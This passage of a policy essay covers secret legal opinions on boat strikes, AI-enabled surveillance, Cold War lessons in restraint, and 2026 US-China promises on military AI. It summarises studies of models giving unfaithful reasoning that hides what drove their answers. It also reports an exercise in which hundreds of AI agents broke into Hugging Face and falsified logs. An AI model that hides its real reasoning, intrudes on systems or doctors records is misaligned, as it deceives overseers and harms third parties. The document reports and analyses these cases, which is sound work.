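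Engelmayer rejected two of the government's claims of privilege on 30 September, ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reported. The remaining claim relies on the privilege that protects advice to the president. To rule on it, he gave the government 14 days from 27 October to tell him in confidence who had read the document, when and for what purpose, according to ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026). The document was still classified in late November.

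The administration was much more open about its January 2026 operation to seize Nicolás Maduro. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the Office of Legal Counsel finished its opinion on 23 December, 11 days before the raid, and that the Justice Department released a redacted version 10 days after the raid. But Just Security says the office relied heavily on the president's own determinations of fact and law. Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, argues that lawyers who want to "get to yes" do unreliable work. If he is right, the opinion was a pretext even though it was written before the raid.

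Later review of the boat strikes has had limited results. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade* describes an inspector general's report that the military paused the strikes in late June 2026, partly to evaluate its procedures, and resumed them in August with revised guidance for identifying boats. The military would not explain the changes. The New Republic's *Trump’s Entire “Drug Boat” Story Collapses Thanks to His Own Evidence* reports that American forces destroyed eight fishing boats off Ecuador between 28 August and 16 September, and that all of the nearly 200 surviving crew members have gone free. The new guidance may not have applied to these attacks, since the *Washington Post* has reported that the CIA carried out attacks on Ecuadorian boats.

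Senators could also use a judicial nomination as leverage to get the opinion. Trump has nominated T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the office and signed the opinion, to a lifetime judgeship. TPM's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own* notes that in 2014 senators used David Barron's nomination to make the Obama administration hand over, on the eve of the vote, a secret opinion he had written on killing American citizens with drones.

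### Surveillance without many analysts

AI could make the power taken in 2001 much cheaper to use. Listening to a million hours of recorded calls would occupy about 570 full-time analysts for a year. Transcribing them would cost $360,000 at the 0.6 cents a minute that OpenAI charged when it opened its Whisper speech-recognition model to developers in 2023. A language model could then search the transcripts for any topic an official named. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees to watch 16 million people in 1989, but could not read most of what they collected.

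Staff have been a safeguard as well as an expense, because some of them object. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, told the *New York Times* about the wiretapping, and Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, revealed a room where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. An agency that replaced most of its analysts with software would have fewer potential whistleblowers. Emergency powers might also last longer. Governments give up some of them because they are expensive to maintain, and taxpayers would have less reason to complain about cheaper ones.

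The clearest example so far comes from China. In Xinjiang, police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data from checkpoints, phones and household visits and flag people as suspicious. A leaked official document records that in one week of June 2017 it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, and that officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and detained 706 as criminals. In August 2018 a Chinese official told a United Nations committee that there were no re-education centres. That October the regional government revised its regulations to provide a legal basis for them. The state made the denial and then the excuse that Kant described, and no court could demand its reasons. Modern AI was not essential, however. Human Rights Watch examined the police's app for the system in 2019 and found that many of the rules were simple, such as flagging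 people who used an unusual amount of electricity.

Democracies use such tools too. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students.

### Rationales written by machines

Officials can also use a language model to write the justification. The best-documented example involves a small use of force. In November 2025 the federal judge Sara Ellis, ruling on the conduct of immigration agents in Chicago, described body-camera footage of an agent giving ChatGPT a brief description of an encounter and several images, and asking it to write the narrative for a report. She thought this might explain why the agents' reports on their use of force did not match the footage. Six months earlier, a White House commission had cited nonexistent studies in a report on children's health. Journalists found traces of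 ChatGPT in the references, but the White House blamed formatting. Nobody has shown that a government lawyer used AI to write an opinion on surveillance or war.

If officials used an AI model to draft legal justifications, the greatest temptation would be to keep asking until it approved. Suppose a model supports a doubtful operation in only one draft out of five. An official who requests ten independent drafts has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one that approves, and he can keep the others from his superiors. A president can also shop for lawyers, but that takes longer, and the lawyers he rejects remember their advice. A critic could use the same model to find the strongest precedents against an opinion. Asked for those against Yoo's, it would very likely have named the case he left out.

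A different problem arises when the model makes the judgement and officials then ask it for its reasons, because its explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. Researchers call such an explanation unfaithful. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always (A). On new questions the models chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and defended it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

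Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still justify an answer reached another way. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Another Anthropic team, led by Jack Lindsey, traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku during a hard calculation for which the user had suggested an answer. The model worked backwards from the suggestion to produce intermediate steps that led to it.

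An intelligence officer could unintentionally create the same conditions. If his request mentions that a man is probably a courier for terrorists, the model may reach that conclusion because of the remark but cite the man's travel as the reason. The officer's superiors would then read an invented reason.

The experiments probably overstate how often this would happen, because they used hints that models could follow with hardly any reasoning. In 2025 the research group METR used hints too complicated to follow with so little reasoning, and the models' written reasoning nearly always revealed that they had used them. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested ordinary questions without hints. They asked separately whether X was larger than Y and whether Y was larger than X, and looked for models that consistently justified the same answer to both. They found signs of this in 13 per cent of question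 pairs for GPT-4o mini but in far less than 1 per cent for the best reasoning models. None of these studies used intelligence files, where the right answer may stay unknown for years.

### What logs and later review can do

Because a model's explanation may be false, investigators should rely more on records of what happened. A log of every query and answer would show whether an official had a rationale before he acted and how many unfavourable drafts he discarded. Engelmayer has had to order the government to work out who read a paper opinion and when. A document system could have recorded this automatically.

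Someone still has to keep the records. Draft One is a program that writes police reports from body-camera audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that it did not save its original drafts, so nobody could tell which words came from the officer. California then required police to keep the first draft of any report written with AI. The trend in Washington is less encouraging. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama* notes that Gaiser's office has declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. After the near miss with the Chinese ship, a White House official promised to preserve all the records the law requires, but that may now be fewer than Congress intended.

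Reviewing a decision afterwards is also the only way to punish a mistake that nobody caught in time. A record made at the time is fairer to officials, because reviewers who know how an operation ended tend to think the outcome was obvious. But review without consequences does little to deter the next government. Congress ordered the inspectors general to investigate the wiretapping, but the same law protected the companies. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody for the surveillance, although it investigated Tamm for years before dropping the case.

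A government could use a hash to prove when it wrote a secret legal opinion without revealing the contents. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one comma in the file changes the code. If the Office of Legal Counsel gave a court the hash of each opinion on the day it was finished, the court could later confirm that nobody had altered or backdated the text. The office would have to register every opinion, including those that went against the president. Otherwise, it could prepare several and reveal only the convenient one. Even then, the hash would prove only the date. The opinion on Venezuela would have passed this test whether or not different legal advice would have stopped the raid.

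## How institutions have learned restraint

Good records can show reviewers what went wrong, but a government learns from a mistake only if it changes how it works and keeps the change. Since 1945 governments have done this after a nuclear crisis, a spying scandal and a series of collisions at sea. In other cases they hid the danger, or signed a treaty and broke it.

### What counts as learning

In *Learning and foreign policy*, the political scientist Jack Levy (1994) defined learning as any change in beliefs, skills or procedures that results from observing and interpreting experience. The beliefs may be about cause and effect, such as whether threats make rivals back down, or about the situation, such as whether a particular rival wants war.

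A lesson need not be correct or peaceful under this definition. Truman in Korea, Eden at Suez and Johnson in Vietnam all invoked the "lessons of Munich", meaning that appeasing an aggressor invites more aggression. Levy thinks such lessons often influence policy far more than the evidence justifies. The restraint claim therefore holds only if governments learn caution in particular.

Joseph Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, distinguished simple learning, which changes only a state's means, from complex learning, which also changes its aims. Soviet arms control illustrates both. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, Khrushchev often presented peaceful coexistence as a tool for defeating capitalism. Mikhail Gorbachev held that the two great powers could be secure only together. He unilaterally halted underground nuclear tests from 1985 to 1987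 and let American scientists bring seismic equipment to the Soviet Union to verify the halt.

A state can also behave better without learning anything. Bar-Siman-Tov, in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, uses Ernst Haas's idea of adaptation, in which a state changes its behaviour but not its beliefs about cause and effect. A state that stops attacking because its rival has become too strong, but still believes that force works, has only adapted. Simple learning is hard to tell from adaptation, and researchers don't agree on the vocabulary. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found five uses of "learning" in studies of foreign policy, including a neorealist one that covers little more than sensible adjustment to the balance of power.

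Several kinds of evidence help to tell learning from adaptation:

- Internal papers show officials changing their minds before the policy changed, and giving experience as the reason.
- Leaders who faced the same balance of power but held different beliefs acted differently.
- The restraint continues after the rival weakens.
- The state also holds back where nobody could punish it.

Historians can rarely check all four. *Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev, at least compares theories of learning with other explanations for his conduct, including the nuclear balance and the Soviet quarrel with China.

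### The Cuban crisis, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving urgent cables to a Western Union messenger who arrived by bicycle. In June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

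Public alarm about nuclear testing had been growing since March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958. The crisis then gave leaders a reason to finish, and they did so by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on how to inspect for them.

Both rules lasted. Leaders used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, and the three signatories never tested in the atmosphere again. But France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The United States moved its tests underground and conducted more of them after the treaty than before it, so the treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race.

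Kennedy seems to have changed his beliefs as well as his tactics. In a June 1963 speech, he asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials learned from the crisis to communicate, but also to arm. The diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that his country would never let itself be caught like that again, and over the following years the Soviet Union built more than a thousand long-range missiles.

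### The Church Committee and the surveillance law

In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate set up a committee under Frank Church the next month. It found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters, and that since 1945 telegraph companies had been giving the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams. When a senator asked the NSA's deputy director whether officials had considered the legality of one surveillance plan, he said it had not come up in the discussion.

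Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in October 1978, nearly four years after Hersh's article and 33 years after the copying of telegrams began. Both houses also created permanent intelligence committees. The act's requirement for a court order lasted 23 years, until President Bush secretly set it aside in 2001.

No foreign rival forced this change, so adaptation to a rival's strength cannot explain it. But Congress did the learning, not the agencies. They had known about their own programmes for decades without concluding that they should stop, and the NSA ended the copying of telegrams only in May 1975, under pressure from investigators. The new court also approved nearly every application it received before 2001. It may have been too lenient, or officials may have stopped proposing searches they could not defend to a judge.

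### The agreement on incidents at sea

During the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, aimed their guns at each other and steered on collision courses to see who would turn away. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two navies had an agreement by May 1972. It prohibited their ships from simulating attacks on each other and from shining searchlights at each other's bridges. It also required an annual meeting where naval officers could review the year's incidents without involving diplomats.

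These meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other cooperation stopped. Nye cites a study in which Sean Lynn-Jones calls the agreement a "quiet success for arms control". Even so, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. Both navies still prepared to sink each other in a war, so they had learned to change their means but not their aims. Bar-Siman-Tov expects such arrangements between roughly equal sides, because neither can hope to gain much alone, and the Soviet navy had grown quickly in the 1960s.

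The United States and China have had less success. Their 1998 agreement to hold talks on safety at sea contained no detailed rules. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The two countries did not agree on rules for encounters between ships until November 2014. After a senior American politician visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended the safety talks for more than a year. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts by Chinese aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. China objects to the American patrols themselves, so it is less interested in rules that make them safer than Moscow was when it ran similar patrols.

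### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

Japan dropped plague-infected fleas on the Chinese city of Ningbo in 1940. After the war, the United States gave the Japanese scientists immunity in return for their data and kept the arrangement secret. Governments could then study how to use the weapons, but the public learned little about the reasons for banning them.

American opinion turned against chemical and biological weapons after March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah. A nerve agent had probably killed them, but the scandal also drew attention to biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up the American biological programme. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear arms, and feared that poorer states could copy them cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing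 and stockpiling them, opened for signature in April 1972.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. The programme continued even under Gorbachev, whose nuclear policy is the standard example of complex learning. Russia admitted it only in 1992. Evidently, what one part of a government learns may not reach another, particularly when the other part is secret.

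### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that this is partly because officials came to regard using nuclear weapons as wrong. She studied American decisions about Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Some officials complained about the prohibition, which is good evidence that they felt bound by it. In 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, but they failed to do so.

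Fear of retaliation could also explain this behaviour. North Korea and North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union, which supported them, did. The military may also have had practical reasons not to use small nuclear weapons in Vietnam, since a 1967 study by American scientists found that they would bring no decisive advantage there. But Nye quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought American caution might have come more from moral and public relations concerns than from fear of escalation. The early years support Gaddis's view, because the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, although the United States had very few bombs at the time.

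The nuclear taboo may be weaker among the public. In a 2015 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, close to 60 per cent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved about 20,000 American soldiers. Approving a strike in a survey is easier than ordering one, but the result suggests that a leader who broke the taboo might have public support.

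China may provide a clearer test. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It gave up little by promising this, because it had only a handful of bombs and attacking a superpower would have been suicidal. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024. If the arsenal reaches a point where striking first is more attractive, and China still keeps its promise and trains its forces accordingly, that would be evidence that its restraint comes from conviction and not just weakness.

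### Why organisations hide their near-accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan gives the most detailed reasons for doubting that organisations learn. He searched American military records for nuclear accidents that almost happened. Late on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida because someone had run a test tape while the system was in use.

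In November 1979, 17 years after the mistake in New Jersey, a training program made screens at the main American warning centre show a massive Soviet attack, and fighters took off. The command built a separate site for such tests only after this false alarm.

Sagan explains why institutions learn so little from warnings of this kind. It is often unclear what caused an incident, or whether it shows that the safeguards failed or worked. Commanders want to avoid blame, so they prefer the reassuring interpretation. Operators in the field leave mistakes out of their reports, and secrecy keeps units from hearing about each other's mistakes. Levy cites a similar finding by Lloyd Etheredge about the Bay of Pigs, that the government failed to learn partly because telling the truth was risky for subordinates.

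Stephen Van Evera extends the argument to whole governments in his essay *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas*. Anyone who evaluates a policy threatens the jobs and budgets of the people who run it, and they can usually cut the evaluator's funds, transfer him or ignore him. Universities and newspapers could evaluate policy from outside, but they often lack the information or don't want to give offence. States therefore keep beliefs that suit their bureaucracies. This would help explain why European general staffs still believed in attack in 1914, a decade after machine guns and trenches had caused terrible losses in the war between Russia and Japan.

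Some dangerous organisations do learn, however. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in California studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do hazardous work every day with few serious accidents. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing if he sees something wrong, and officers praise people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a Virginia mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding, but the airline had warned only its own pilots. By 1976 pilots could report errors in confidence to NASA, which had no power to regulate or punish them.

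These organisations get constant practice and find out quickly when they are wrong. Nuclear commanders cannot rehearse a real nuclear war, so the reply to Sagan is weakest for the accidents that worry him most. An agency that uses an AI model for thousands of routine reports a day could learn the model's weaknesses as quickly as a carrier's crew learns from its mistakes, provided that people check the reports and admit the errors. It would learn much less about how the same model performs in a crisis.

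### Whether AI moves too fast

If institutions need years to learn and AI changes in months, each rule may arrive too late. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks models can complete 80 per cent of the time doubles about every four months. Length is the time a skilled person would need for the task. The table compares that pace with the older cases.

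| Rule | When the danger began | Years from danger to rule | Public shock | Months from shock to rule | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | 14 | Cuban crisis, October 1962 | 8 | 2 |
| Partial test ban, August 1963 | Fallout from larger bombs, 1954 | 9 | Cuban crisis, October 1962 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Incidents at sea, May 1972 | Harassment at sea, early 1960s | About 10 | *Walker* collisions, May 1967 | 60 | 15 |
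| Biological weapons, April 1972 | Attack on Ningbo, 1940 | 32 | Sheep deaths, March 1968 | 49 | 12 |
| Surveillance law, October 1978 | Copying of telegrams, 1945 | 33 | Hersh's article, December 1974 | 46 | 11.5 |

Suppose a model can do a task that takes a person eight hours. After two doublings, which is how long it took to agree on the hotline, it could do a task that takes four working days. After 15 doublings, it could do one that takes about 130 years. The trend can't be relied on for that long, but after even half as many doublings, a regulator would be writing rules for systems that no longer resembled the ones that caused the alarm.

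The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the length of a task doesn't measure its danger. A model that can do a year of bookkeeping may be harmless, while a few minutes' work on the wrong intelligence report can lead a military to launch aircraft. Explosive power was a similar measure for nuclear weapons. Between the Hiroshima bomb and the largest Soviet test in 1961, the record yield grew more than 3,000-fold, doubling about every 17 months, but the danger did not double with it. After 1961 the superpowers stopped setting records, but the danger remained because it depended more on the number of weapons, their accuracy and how quickly leaders might fire them.

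Some rules also remain useful as technology changes. The agreement on incidents at sea governs how captains behave, so new ships did not make it obsolete. A rule that a person must decide on any use of nuclear weapons would likewise still apply as AI models improve. The surveillance law, by contrast, distinguished between wire and radio communications, and became harder to apply when international calls moved from satellites to cables. AI rules that depend on a technical threshold, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, are likely to become outdated in the same way.

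Institutions can act within months. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, the US Navy set up a safety programme in about two months, and it has never lost a submarine certified under that programme. But the navy could order its own shipyards to comply, whereas an agreement between rivals needs the consent of both governments. The hotline and the test ban came quickly after the Cuban missile crisis because people had already worked out most of the details.

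The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) suggests that the point at which a risk is locked in is a better deadline than the next doubling. It advises policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive before then, and whether anyone can speed up its collection. A rule on chatbots may still be mostly effective if it comes a year late, because a faulty chatbot can be withdrawn in an afternoon, but if AI gave one state a permanent lead, a rule that came even a month late would be useless.

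### When governments learned

A visible shock preceded every rule in the table. *Learning, Realism, and Alliances* (1994), by Dan Reiter, proposes that states tend to learn only from events as large as major wars and depressions, and that they draw simple lessons about which policies succeed or fail. But a shock is not always enough to change leaders' minds. Bar-Siman-Tov asks why the war of 1973 did so when four Arab-Israeli wars between 1948 and 1970 had not, and finds no certain answer. A new leader sometimes helps, because he is less committed to the old policy.

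Somebody also had to disclose the danger. Hersh's article started the process that led to the surveillance law. The false alarms of 1962 stayed secret, and the same kind of mistake recurred. The near miss with the Chinese ship in 2026 could easily have stayed secret too if four people had not spoken to CNN.

An independent body mattered most where an organisation had to correct itself. The Church Committee could demand files and did not depend on the agencies for its budget. NASA could collect pilots' reports of their own mistakes because it had no power over their licences. The two navies managed without such a body because each could complain to the other.

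Agreements between states also needed a rival willing to reciprocate. Hatz describes a brief period after 1945 when governments seriously discussed giving control of nuclear technology to an international organisation. The shock of Hiroshima was fresh and the plans were ready, but Moscow saw the American proposal as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. The satellites that ended the missile gap also helped, because each side could later use its own to check agreements on missiles.

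A state's restraint can fail to persuade a rival that does not notice it or believe it. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons. In December 1991, 22 years after Nixon's decision to end the American programme, he toured its former sites and saw that the Americans had stopped.

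## Whether states are restraining themselves over AI

Since 2024, governments and companies have made a series of promises about military and frontier AI. Such a promise restrains a government only if it rules out something the government might want to do. It counts for more if outsiders can check it, and if whoever made it has already kept it when breaking it would have been convenient. These were the main promises as of late November 2026.

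| Restraint | What it covers | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | "Major" military actions | Nobody |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Warnings about serious AI incidents | The other side, if it notices the incident |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Two more years of drafting | The other parties |
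| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Approval of autonomous weapons | Pentagon officials, who report to Congress |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies' internal controls | An outside auditor |
| Suppliers' contract terms | The military's use of one company's models | The supplier, to the extent it can see that use |

### Promises about human control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it. But they gave up little by agreeing, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The agreement also doesn't cover the use of AI to produce the information a president would rely on. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had gone further and promised human control over the steps that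 inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out, but Russia joined neither that commitment nor the one made in Lima.

Donald Trump and Xi seem to have extended the idea to other weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this.

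Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no major operation should begin without human involvement. A commander who launched 1,000 drones and let their software pick every target would meet the second condition but not the first. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. He added that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents.

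The understanding has not slowed the competition. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the rule was drafted by the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury, which also leads the AI talks with China. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes Trump both announcing "joint guardrails" with Xi and repeating his slogan about winning AI.

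### The incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the subject super intelligence and Beijing calls it AI. Both governments promised another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

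By then China and the United States had already held a first round of dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, as China's commerce ministry announced in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the round. On 21 November the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round would take place on 27 November, again under the trade mechanism. As of 24 November the governments were on course to meet their deadline, and their presidents had already discussed AI in Shenzhen. Linking the dialogue to trade gives it a regular place on the calendar, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it.

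Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel was still only a plan. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

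Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

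An incident in July 2026 shows why domestic reporting has to come first. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, the Chinese government would have faced an apparent American attack for that week, and the White House would have had no explanation to give.

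China has suspended this kind of contact before, breaking off talks on safety at sea in 2022. The talks did not resume until April 2024. The US and China have held them twice a year since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, and their officers were in Shanghai during the Shenzhen summit to agree on next year's programme. The talks outlasted a political crisis but were unavailable during it, when a channel for handling incidents would matter most.

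### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The laws of war already apply to such weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

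The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties, which decide by consensus, instead agreed that a group of government experts should draw up an instrument within two years and recommend whether to make it binding. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a "significant achievement" and says a binding treaty is still possible.

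The conference made some progress, because the experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument and not just discuss one. But Russian objections to procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, as InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported. The delegates also never reviewed how well states were following the existing rules.

A majority of states could write a treaty elsewhere. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Campaigners took this route with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and obtained strict bans that the United States, Russia and China did not join. Fear can weaken such bans. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they expected to need mines against Russia.

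The ban on blinding lasers, which the major powers accepted in 1995, is a more hopeful precedent. States agreed to it before their armies depended on the weapon. The two-year delay therefore hurts the chances of a similar ban on autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon is already creating a command to use them.

### Rules inside the two governments

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

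The department can change the directive without asking Congress, and Hegseth's waiver board can waive the directive's requirements. Congress has mostly required information. Defence acts passed since 2023 require the department to tell congressional committees when it changes the directive or grants a waiver, and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed. The act for 2025 also declares that AI should not compromise the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

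These laws give legislators warning of a change, but legislators can stop it only by passing another law. Senator Mark Kelly proposed two such laws in June 2026. According to Frudd, they aim to preserve human judgement, accountability and skills in the armed forces. Neither had passed by late November.

China has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, not the armed forces. It has said at the UN that it favours banning unacceptable autonomous weapons, but its 2022 proposal defined them so narrowly that almost any weapon an army would want to buy falls outside the definition. Among other things, an unacceptable weapon would have to be impossible to switch off once launched and able to learn beyond what people expected.

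Beijing nonetheless calls for international rules. In November 2026 its foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart signed a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI, according to Elbalad News' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) wants the UN to be the main forum. But at a summit in Spain in February, China and the United States declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that about 35 countries accepted.

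The Chinese Communist Party may have its own reason to keep people in charge of weapons, since it insists on absolute control of the army and has little to gain from weapons that act without orders. This would restrain China even without a treaty. But it might only keep decisions with senior commanders, who could still rely heavily on advice from AI.

### A supplier that refused

Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. In February 2026, Hegseth gave the company a deadline to accept any lawful use, and it refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

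Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the measures on 26 March because she thought the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute, partly because it did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during a war. Both decisions were preliminary and concerned how the government may treat a supplier. Neither judged whether the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

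Anthropic kept its conditions despite heavy pressure, but they restricted only the use of its own models. The Pentagon signed agreements with eight other suppliers on 1 May. Even if each of them had independently had a 50% chance of refusing the same uses, the chance of all eight refusing would have been less than 1 in 250. Anthropic's conditions also allowed some use in war, as the use of Claude for targeting in Iran showed.

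The dispute also gave Chinese officials evidence about whether Washington will keep people in control of force. The government punished a company for insisting on that control, but a judge ruled against the president within a month of the designation.

### Pauses and the White House accord

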